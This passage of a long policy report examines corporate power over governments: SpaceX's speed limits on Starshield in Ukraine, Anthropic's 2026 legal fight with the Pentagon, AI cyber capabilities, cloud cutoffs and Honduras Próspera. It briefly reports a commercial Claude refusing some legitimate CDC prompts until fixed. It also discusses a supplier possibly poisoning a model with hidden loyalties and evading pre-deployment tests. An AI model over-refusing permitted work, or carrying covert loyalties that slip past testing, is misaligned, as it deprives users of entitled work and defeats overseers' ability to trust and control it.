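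This arrangement should have made clear who was in charge, but it also gave Washington a new way to put pressure on Kyiv. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine did not sign a deal over its minerals. Musk denied the report, and in March he said he would never use the service as a bargaining chip. When Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said Poland was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's service and might look for another supplier, Musk called him a "small man".

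Poland's payments made up about 0.25 per cent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, so losing them would hardly have hurt the company. A Starlink cutoff, however, could have been disastrous for Ukraine.

Starlink has also failed by accident. On 24 July 2025 a software failure took it down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said it had gone down along the entire front.

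### SpaceX locks out Russian terminals

Russian units had been getting terminals through third countries, and by early 2026 they were mounting them on attack drones. Fedorov, by then defence minister, asked SpaceX for help. The company first imposed a low speed limit, which made the terminals useless on fast drones, and in February it began allowing only terminals that Ukraine had registered to connect.

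Both sides acknowledged that this worked. Russian military bloggers complained of lost communications, and Ukraine recaptured about 200 square kilometres in five days in mid-February, according to AFP's analysis of maps from the Institute for the Study of War. The institute thought Ukraine was probably exploiting the cut-off. But Moscow was restricting Telegram, a messaging app its soldiers also used, at about the same time, so the gains can't all be credited to the loss of Starlink.

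In this case SpaceX agreed to Kyiv's request, and Ukraine benefited. But SpaceX had also shown that it could limit terminals' speed across a whole front, and Ukraine had no control over when the company would do so again.

That summer Zelensky wanted permission to use Starlink for strikes inside Russia, where Musk did not allow it. *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat* (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026) reports that he asked Trump in the Oval Office in late July to help persuade Musk, and that Trump made no commitment. The account rests on one anonymous source, although Senator Mike Rounds described a similar request on the record. Musk had reason to be careful, because two NATO countries' intelligence services suspected Russia of developing a weapon that would release clouds of shrapnel into the orbits Starlink uses.

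Governments that supply weapons set conditions too. The United States barred Ukraine from firing longer-range American missiles into Russia until November 2024. Ukraine knew which government had made the rule, and Congress could question the officials responsible. With Starlink, the president of a country at war asked another president to appeal to a businessman on his behalf.

### The October speed limit

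On 13 October 2026 Zelensky told the American broadcaster NPR that the Trump administration had threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless Ukraine stopped attacking Russian oil refineries. The next day Beskrestnov reported that Starshield terminals were losing their connection above about 160 kilometres per hour. Ukraine had received no warning, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). A launch analyst told The Insider that ordinary Starlink had stopped working on drones above that speed in 2025, so drones had relied on Starshield to stay connected at higher speeds.

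The limit mattered most for air defence. Russia's jet-powered Shahed drones fly at more than 400 kilometres per hour, and Ukraine had recently learned to chase them with interceptor drones controlled through Starshield. If defenders spot a Shahed 50 kilometres away, flying at 400 kilometres per hour, they have seven and a half minutes before it reaches them. In that time, an interceptor flying at 450 kilometres per hour can cover 56 kilometres, but one limited to 160 kilometres per hour can cover only 20. Each launch site therefore protects a much smaller area, and a slow interceptor cannot catch a Shahed that has already passed it.

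Commanders reported lost drones and disrupted missions. The speed limit also affected helicopters that hunted slower, propeller-driven Shaheds. SpaceX fixed some other outages after Ukraine complained, but it left the limit in place. Beskrestnov said Ukraine was asking about a separate Starshield package for aircraft, which had no speed limit and cost much more.

Ukraine's government, soldiers and several news organisations reported the limit, so its existence is well established. There is less evidence of how much damage it did, because no one has published a count of the missions or lives lost as a result.

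### Who gave the order

Musk wrote within hours that limits on Starshield were "decided by the US military and ultimately POTUS" (the president). On 15 October Banco and Slattery reported for Reuters that the order had come from inside the White House. Their sources, two American officials and a Western official, said Defense Department leaders had received a message that the service for Ukraine's military needed to be slowed. The sources did not say who in the White House had made the decision or who was responsible for carrying it out.

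Trump denied responsibility the next day. "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon," he told reporters, adding that as far as he knew nothing had changed. Vice President Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, while the secretaries of state and defence issued denials (Blann and Morton, 2026, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*).

On 20 October the *Wall Street Journal* gave a different account. *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine* (Ward, Andrews and Dawsey, 2026) cited officials and other people who said Musk had ordered the slowdown himself. The White House had informally investigated who was responsible. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also reported that the limit was Musk's decision.

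These accounts may describe different parts of the same decision. Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026) summarises a *Telegraph* report that Musk had proposed the limit to Trump. One of the *Telegraph*'s four sources said Trump had agreed. Someone at the White House could then have told the Pentagon while Musk told his engineers. In that case, Reuters' sources would have seen the message, and the *Journal*'s sources would have known whose idea it was.

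During the uproar, SpaceX representatives called the White House so that both would say they had coordinated beforehand. SpaceX would hardly have needed to do that if it had been given a clear order. The *Journal*'s sources also disagreed about whether Musk and Trump had discussed the limit before Musk imposed it, and some officials told the paper that Musk had acted alone.

All these sources were anonymous, and many had something to gain. Officials could avoid blame by naming Musk, and Musk could do the same by naming the president. Still, the idea probably came from Musk, and at least some people in the White House probably knew about it early. It is much less clear whether he needed their permission.

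The motive is also uncertain. Ward and colleagues report that both Musk and Trump were angry about Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries, which Trump blamed for high energy prices. But Beskrestnov said the drones that attacked the refineries did not use Starshield. If the limit was a response to those attacks, it could only have worked as a punishment or a threat, by weakening Ukraine's defences until Kyiv changed its policy. That would be leverage in the strict sense, but nobody has publicly confirmed a demand that Ukraine stop the attacks.

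### The limit lifts and returns

Kyiv negotiated with both SpaceX and the Pentagon. On 24 October, after a restriction that had lasted more than a week, Ukraine's defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, announced that terminals were again holding stable connections at more than 400 kilometres per hour. He credited "direct dialogue" and Zelensky's diplomacy with Washington.

The relief was short. On 12 November Zelensky said that for several days units along the front and in occupied territory had recorded a speed limit of 161 kilometres per hour, and that some Russian strikes had got through as a result. A SpaceX official replied, "This is false. There has been no change." Altman (2026), in *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, could not independently verify Zelensky's claim. But Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, had heard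 the same that week from a unit, which said that its drones for hitting supplies behind the front had to fly more slowly and that the Russians were intercepting more of them.

Some Ukrainians suspected that the limit was meant to make Kyiv give up territory, since American negotiators were meeting Vladimir Putin at the time. But *US wants Ukraine's strikes closer to the front* (Vivdych, 2026) reported on 23 November that Elbridge Colby of the Pentagon was urging Ukraine to strike closer to the front. Yet the limit slowed some of the drones Ukraine used for such strikes. The White House and the Pentagon may have wanted different things, or nobody may have been coordinating the satellite service with American policy.

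By early December, Kyiv had said that SpaceX cited a technical issue, while Musk had said that he restricted only Starlink, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?*. A senior NATO official told a Ukrainian broadcaster that the alliance had not yet determined who was making the decisions, The New Voice of Ukraine reports in *NATO confused about what is going on with Starshield in Ukraine*.

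On 2 December Secretary of State Marco Rubio offered another explanation. He said that Starlink was working normally under a commercial contract, but that Starshield came under a defence contract that the United States controlled and was not yet operating in Ukraine because the contracts were unfinished. Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026) reports these remarks but does not reconcile them with the fact that Ukraine had been using Starshield for months. Militarnyi's *Starshield Contract Expires in 2027* (2026) had described an existing agreement between Ukraine and the US government that runs until mid-2027. Rubio may have had a new contract in mind.

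### A home government and a foreign customer

Ukraine's position was much the same whoever gave the October order. It had no American court or regulator to turn to, and its soldiers could not wait for one to act. It could only complain publicly and ask Washington for help. Unlike Brazil, it relied heavily on Starlink and had no comparable company assets to freeze.

During these years, someone outside Ukraine decided where it could use its main military network and how fast its drones could fly while connected to it. This was power over how a state used force, but not final authority over Ukraine. The Ukrainian government still commanded its army, chose its targets and attacked Russian refineries despite American objections.

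The United States has a different relationship with SpaceX because it licenses the company, buys from it and can give it lawful orders. SpaceX is not known to have defied an American order in any of these episodes. The Crimean case even suggests that the company defers to the US government, if Musk meant what he said about obeying Biden. Ukraine's experience therefore supports the view that a company can have authority over a foreign customer, but not the view that SpaceX is beyond its own government's control.

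The events of October raise doubt about whether the US government was in control. If Musk did act alone, a contractor changed a military service that the government was supposed to control, and the White House had to investigate what had happened. The government would still have had the legal right to decide, but SpaceX's engineers could have acted first. To reverse the change, an official would have had to notice it, establish who had ordered it and be willing to confront Musk.

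If the White House did approve the limit, the arrangement had a different advantage for both it and the company, since each could say the other was responsible. A foreign government that depends on an American company may therefore depend on two decision-makers, either of whom could cut it off without having to admit it.

### America's own reliance

The US government's dependence on SpaceX makes its power over the company harder to use. At the end of 2025, SpaceX operated more than 9,000 of the world's roughly 14,000 working satellites. Its Falcon 9 rocket made 165 flights that year, about half of all orbital launches.

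About three-quarters of the SpaceX launches in that figure carried the company's own Starlink satellites. Excluding those flights, SpaceX made about a fifth of the world's other launches. That is a large share but not a monopoly, since China launches dozens of rockets a year. But the Pentagon cannot put a spy satellite on a Chinese rocket, so its concern is how many American rockets are ready to fly.

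In April 2025 the US Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 of the 54 missions in its next main round of launch contracts. United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, got 19, and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, got seven. The split looks sensible, but the Space Force moved several GPS satellites to SpaceX's Falcon 9 because United Launch Alliance's new Vulcan rocket was late, and SpaceX flew nearly all the programme's missions in 2025.

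The American military relies on SpaceX for satellites as well as launches. The Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer, according to the Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine* (2026). SpaceX also builds spy satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office, the US agency that operates them. An American general could therefore face a failure of the same constellation that Ukraine uses, though the US government could at least order SpaceX to restore service.

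NASA depends on SpaceX in a similar way. Boeing's Starliner was supposed to give it an American alternative to SpaceX's Dragon for taking astronauts to the International Space Station, but Starliner's thrusters malfunctioned on its first crewed test in 2024. NASA brought it home without its two astronauts, who returned on a Dragon the following March. Russia's Soyuz can still carry Americans, but relying on it during a dispute with SpaceX would be awkward. NASA has also hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will push the station out of orbit when it is retired.

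Musk's brief threat to retire Dragon was alarming because NASA could not have bought another American crew capsule that year at any price.

### Substitutes and when they arrive

A network with few satellites has gaps. At Starlink's usual height of about 550 kilometres, a satellite that must be at least 25 degrees above a user's horizon can serve roughly 0.5 per cent of the Earth's surface at a time. If 100 such satellites were spread evenly over the globe, a soldier would have one in view about half the time at best. With 9,000, nearly 50 would be in view. Engineers can choose orbits that favour Ukraine's latitude, but a drone pilot needs a link that never drops, and thousands of pilots need capacity as well as coverage.

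| Network | Scale | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Eutelsat OneWeb (Europe) | about 650 satellites in orbit | operating now |
| Amazon Leo (United States) | 3,236 planned; in January 2026 Amazon expected about 700 by July | Amazon has asked for until July 2028 to launch half |
| IRIS² (European Union) | about 290 planned | full service around 2030 |
| Guowang (China) | about 13,000 planned; fewer than 200 in orbit at the end of 2025 | half due by about 2032 |
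| Qianfan (China) | more than 15,000 planned; just over 100 in orbit at the end of 2025 | target of 2030 |

OneWeb is the only one of these that Ukraine could already use widely. In April 2025 Eutelsat had fewer than a thousand terminals there and hoped to supply 5,000 to 10,000. But a current Starlink satellite carries more than ten times as much data as one of OneWeb's, and OneWeb terminals could cost up to $10,000, against a few hundred dollars for Starlink's. The price matters a great deal for attack drones, because the terminal is destroyed with the drone. OneWeb could usefully keep headquarters and hospitals connected, but it could not replace Starlink in the drone war.

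Amazon's satellite network could eventually offer enough capacity, and it would protect customers against a decision by Musk. They would still be exposed to decisions by the US government, because Amazon is an American company too. Amazon has also bought launches from SpaceX, so for now its progress depends partly on its competitor.

IRIS² is meant to give European governments a network they control, which would protect them against both Musk and Washington, but it is small and years away. China's constellations may become large enough sooner, but Kyiv could hardly trust a country close to Moscow with its military communications. Russia has not found a quick replacement for the terminals it lost in February either. The Insider reported in September that 16 satellites in Russia's planned rival to Starlink had failed to reach their working altitude on schedule.

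Ukraine is building its own network, but Altman says even Ukrainian officials do not expect it to come close to replacing SpaceX's. Ukraine can use mobile networks, fibre-optic cables and radio relays for some tasks, and it might also make interceptors that need a pilot for less of the flight. Each of these would reduce the harm from a cut-off, but Ukraine would still depend on SpaceX. If Ukraine's Starshield agreement lapses in mid-2027, none of the networks in the table is likely to be able to replace Starshield.

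## Who decides when a government depends on a company's AI and cloud services

Ukraine had no court in which to challenge the limit on Starshield. American companies can challenge their government in court, and in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, took its dispute with the Pentagon to two courts. That dispute therefore left a much fuller record of what each side could force the other to do.

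American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than the one for everyone else and allowed, for example, offensive hacking. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a person making the decision.

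### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous killing, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the harm a mistake would cause. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

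Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of whom would ever hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or compel it under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

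Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he stressed that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies and that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat by then.

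The official letter of 4 March was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only customers who used Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts. Losing the government as a customer was a modest threat to Anthropic compared with losing every customer who also sold to the government. The Pentagon agreement could bring in at most about $100 million a year, while Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times as much.

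### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Much of the confusing news coverage since then comes from mixing up the two designations.

| | Section 3252 (defence procurement law) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | an "adversary" | any person |
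| Court | federal district court in San Francisco | federal appeals court in Washington |
| First ruling | designation blocked, 26 March | designation left in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | struck down, 27 August | upheld, 25 September |

In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued an injunction that restored the situation that existed before the dispute. Semafor noted that it left the Pentagon free to hire other contractors. In April, the Washington judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they refused to suspend the other designation, after weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

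Lin's final judgment in August was almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, wrote after the public announcements. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. By the summer the government had conceded that this was not its real concern and that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after Hegseth finalised the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand.

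A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right and was not defying the court, because the designation under the 2018 law had never been suspended. The administration's statements about the company were inconsistent, however. The day before Michael's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said "we trust Anthropic", according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

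On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that such manipulation requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

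The two courts could rule differently on the designations without contradicting each other because different laws applied, but their findings on free speech conflict. Lin found retaliation, while the Washington majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term and not for its opinions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The evidence partly supports both findings. The refusal clearly started the dispute, but if the Pentagon only wanted a different supplier, it did not need to forbid its contractors from buying Claude for their own offices.

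Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but the wider boycott remains unlawful.

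### A veto or a refusal to sell

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Amodei. A supplier that forbids a lawful operation in effect adds a legal restriction for everyone who depends on its product. Older weapons makers do not do this. The journalist Sharon Weinberger told Newsweek for *Tech bros already control us, now they want to control our wars* (2026) that nobody has to ask the head of Lockheed Martin for permission to use its jets.

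Two incidents made the worry more concrete. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it. Even so, a general could reasonably dislike a supplier's executives forming views about a recent operation.

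Anthropic replied that it had only decided what it would sell and had never told the military what to do. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could "just not buy it", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) summarised the argument. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The contract had also included the restrictions from the start, and officials had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while those restrictions were in force. SpaceX's speed limit, by contrast, took effect in Ukraine without warning, during a war.

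Another argument for Anthropic's position is that "all lawful uses" is a less neutral standard than it sounds. In classified work, the executive's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and a court may not review their decisions for years, if ever. Whether people see Anthropic's restrictions as arrogance or as one of the few outside checks on secret surveillance will depend on whether they trust those lawyers.

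Which side is more persuasive depends largely on whether the buyer has alternatives. A refusal by one of five companies selling similar models only delays the government, but if no other company can do the job, being free not to buy is of little use. The Pentagon did have alternatives to Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the Pentagon later brought other AI suppliers into its classified systems. But it still gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that replacing it would take months. The government therefore depended on Anthropic, though far less than it depends on SpaceX to launch satellites.

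Lin thought the government was inconsistent when it threatened Anthropic one week for being essential to national security and the next for endangering it. A supplier can be both, and a defence ministry should worry most about one that the military needs but doesn't trust. The government's case was weak in its evidence for that distrust, which Lin found was mainly Anthropic's criticism in the press.

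The number of willing suppliers also depends on how the government treats those that refuse, since a company that would risk most of its revenue by refusing has little real choice. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises the concern that ordinary licence terms could now count as a security threat. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies and filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so it is not neutral, but its concern is reasonable.

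### What the government could compel

The government could stop buying Claude and insist on its own terms in future contracts. Under the law as it has stood since September, it could also keep Claude out of military systems. It could not make contractors end all their dealings with Anthropic, because Lin's judgment forbids it and neither law gives Hegseth power over companies' unrelated business.

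It is unclear whether the US government could have used the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the act is ambiguous in ways that could help either side. Requiring a company to fill the army's orders first for a product it already sells is a fairly ordinary use of such a law. Making it sell on terms it rejects is more doubtful, and making its engineers train a different model would be more doubtful still. Some experts told AP that using the law in this way would be unprecedented.

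Anthropic's lack of control over a model after delivery may have mattered more than the government's legal powers. Once Anthropic delivers a model to a classified network, it cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. It therefore had no technical way to enforce the two restrictions after delivery, and might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken them. Claude's training could still have led it to refuse some requests. A commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

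This makes AI on a military network different from Starlink. SpaceX can slow a drone immediately, while Anthropic's power comes from supplying the next version of its model, which the Pentagon will want because the old one is falling behind. The Pentagon's remaining worry was that Anthropic might "poison" that next version. This would be a milder form of the hidden loyalties that an AI company could build into an army's systems before a coup. Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would poison a model, and the Pentagon and cloud providers test each version before the military uses it. A careful enough saboteur might get past the tests, but that is equally true of every other supplier.

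### Who gets a new capability first

A government can only argue about the terms for using an AI model if it knows that the model exists and can get access to it. On 7 April 2026, the day before the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided against a general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered it for defensive work to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. This let them repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

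Anthropic briefed senior American officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials on 17 April. At about the same time, according to news reports in the court's file, the White House budget office was preparing rules that would let agencies use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a security risk six weeks earlier.

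Anthropic's position changed between February, when the Pentagon could say that it had many other vendors, and April, when other parts of the government wanted Mythos and could not get an equivalent anywhere else. Nothing in the court's account suggests that Anthropic demanded concessions in exchange for Mythos, so this was not leverage in the strict sense.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was able to try Mythos that month. It already had staff who could run such tests and working relationships with the AI companies. A country with neither could do little but ask for access, and its banks and hospitals had to rely on fixes from the American companies whose software they used.

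Choosing who gets to defend themselves first is a decision about public safety, similar to deciding who gets the first doses of a vaccine. Anthropic had good reason to restrict access, because the first people to use the model widely might have been criminals. A government might not have chosen better. An intelligence agency that learns of a flaw has to decide whether to have it repaired or keep it for spying, and a company that does not spy has no such temptation. Still, the choice fits Marciniak's description of harmful private power fairly well, because the capability mattered, nobody else offered it, and an organisation that Anthropic left out could not appeal to anyone.

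### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both now plan to finish their own move to those standards in the first half of 2027.

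Others learned of the problem in stages. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same move immediately. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that the US government told Britain's cybersecurity agency about the discovery, and that the agency confirmed it was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. Most other governments seem to have found out when the public did, and they still do not know which of their systems to worry about most.

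Security researchers normally tell the people who can repair a flaw before they tell everyone else, and publishing the methods would have helped attackers. But the NSA both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. If it knew the details, it could use them to read other countries' messages until those countries changed their systems. There is no evidence that it has done so, but a foreign minister in Brasília or Jakarta can't check and has to trust two American companies and the American government.

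The episode counts against the idea that AI companies already act as rivals to states. A secret way through other people's encryption would be extremely useful to a company that wanted to seize power, yet both companies reported theirs to their home government. The episode better supports Bremmer's newer worry that companies and the state will act as one, because the weaknesses the companies found gave Washington a head start over every other country.

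### Cloud services and the prosecutor's email

An AI model on a classified network keeps working if the government has a dispute with the company that made it. Email and stored files may become unavailable in a dispute, because the supplier runs those services every day from its own data centres.

Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon had 29 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. In Europe, the three together had about 70 per cent of the market. European suppliers had about 15 per cent, down from 29 per cent in 2017. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers change supplier each year.

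The case of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, alarmed European officials. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on him after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

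Microsoft disputes part of this. It said it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC itself. Both sides agree that Khan lost his Microsoft account and that the court kept its service. It is unclear from Microsoft's wording whether the company or the court's own administrators disconnected him.

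Whoever disabled the account, the decision that made it necessary came from the White House. American sanctions forbid American companies to provide services to sanctioned people, and breaking them can be a crime. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told *Le Monde* that he had also lost his accounts with companies such as Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal. Those companies were obeying the American government.

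Microsoft has also withdrawn services from a government customer without an order from any government. In September 2025 it disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft applied its own terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, under pressure from journalists and employees. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the first article.

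A third case shows that a company can cut off a customer in response to a government other than its own. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, a few days after the European Union sanctioned it. India had not sanctioned Nayara. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week.

A customer loses service whether a company decides to cut it off or the American government orders the company to do so, but the remedies differ. A customer can respond to a company's own decision by relying on its contract, going to court or switching to a competitor, including another American one. A contract with Microsoft is of limited use against an order from the American government, because Microsoft cannot promise to break American law. Moving to Amazon does not help, since Amazon is subject to the same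 law.

### What Europe has done

In April 2025 Microsoft tried to reassure its European customers. It promised to fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, and to arrange for European partners to take over if it lost the case. These promises are useful but would be tested only in a crisis. In June a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, a senior lawyer at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened.

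The EU's Data Act, most of which took effect in September 2025, makes it easier to leave any cloud supplier. Suppliers can require at most two months' notice, and customers should normally be able to move within another 30 days. From January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge for switching. These rules shorten the legal wait but do little to reduce the time engineers need to rewrite software built around one company's tools, which is often longer.

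In October 2025 the European Commission opened a €180 million tender for cloud services for EU institutions and published a scale for rating how far each service is exposed to foreign control. The scale is sensible because suppliers had been selling "sovereign" products without agreeing on what the word meant. In January 2026 Amazon opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany, which has its own European management and can keep running if it is cut off from the rest of the world. That would help if a cable broke or an American data centre failed, but it offers less protection against the US government because Amazon still owns the service.

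Some public bodies have replaced American companies' software or plan to. By October 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software, which anyone may run and modify. The International Criminal Court decided that month to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a package developed for the German government. In January 2026 France announced that its civil servants would stop using Teams and Zoom by 2027 and switch to Visio, a tool the state had built.

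These moves protect against decisions by both Microsoft and Washington, but so far they mostly cover email, documents and video calls, which are among the easiest services to replace. A tax office whose databases run on Amazon's tools would find switching much harder, and a European ministry that wants the most capable AI still has to buy it from an American company or accept an older or weaker model.

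## Whether a company can govern a city against a state's will

Honduras Próspera, an American company, governs a small zone on the Caribbean island of Roatán that has its own taxes, regulations and courts. Honduras's Congress voted to abolish such zones in 2022, and its Supreme Court struck down the law behind them in 2024, but Próspera was still operating in late 2026.

### How the zone law worked

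Honduras needed two attempts to pass that law. In October 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the first version, written for Paul Romer's charter cities. That December Congress removed the four judges who had opposed it, and in January 2013 it amended the constitution again, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), which is openly hostile to the zones. Eight months later Congress passed a law detailing the new Zones for Employment and Economic Development, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. The court, with its new members, upheld the zones in 2014.

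Honduras kept control of defence, foreign relations, elections, passports and criminal law inside the zones. Almost everything else could be decided locally. A national committee appointed by the executive approved each zone's rules, and a technical secretary ran the zone from day to day. Próspera also has a nine-member council, and the company appoints four of its members. Passing a rule takes a two-thirds majority, or six votes, so the company's appointees can block any rule but need two more votes to pass one.

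In Próspera, a business in a regulated industry may choose to follow the regulations of any of several dozen countries, or propose its own rules and insure itself against the harm it might cause. This has attracted clinics selling experimental gene therapies. Most civil disputes go to the zone's own arbitration centre, whose first arbitrators included retired judges from Arizona.

Someone earning $50,000 a year pays the zone about 5 per cent in tax, or $2,500, compared with roughly $9,000 in ordinary Honduran income tax. The zone passes 12 per cent of its tax revenue to the national government, which in this case is $300.

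The law also guaranteed investors that existing zones would keep their rules for at least ten years if Congress repealed it. Próspera argues that a stability agreement and Honduras's investment treaties, including one with Kuwait, extend this to 50 years, which would bind Honduras through a dozen presidential elections. The Kuwaiti treaty matters because Honduras has promised to treat American investors as well as any other country's.

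### Repeal, ruling and claim

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after promising to abolish the zones, and in April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to do so. The vote repealed the ordinary law immediately, but removing the zones from the constitution required a second vote the following year. Congress never held that vote, so Próspera could still cite a constitutional basis for its existence.

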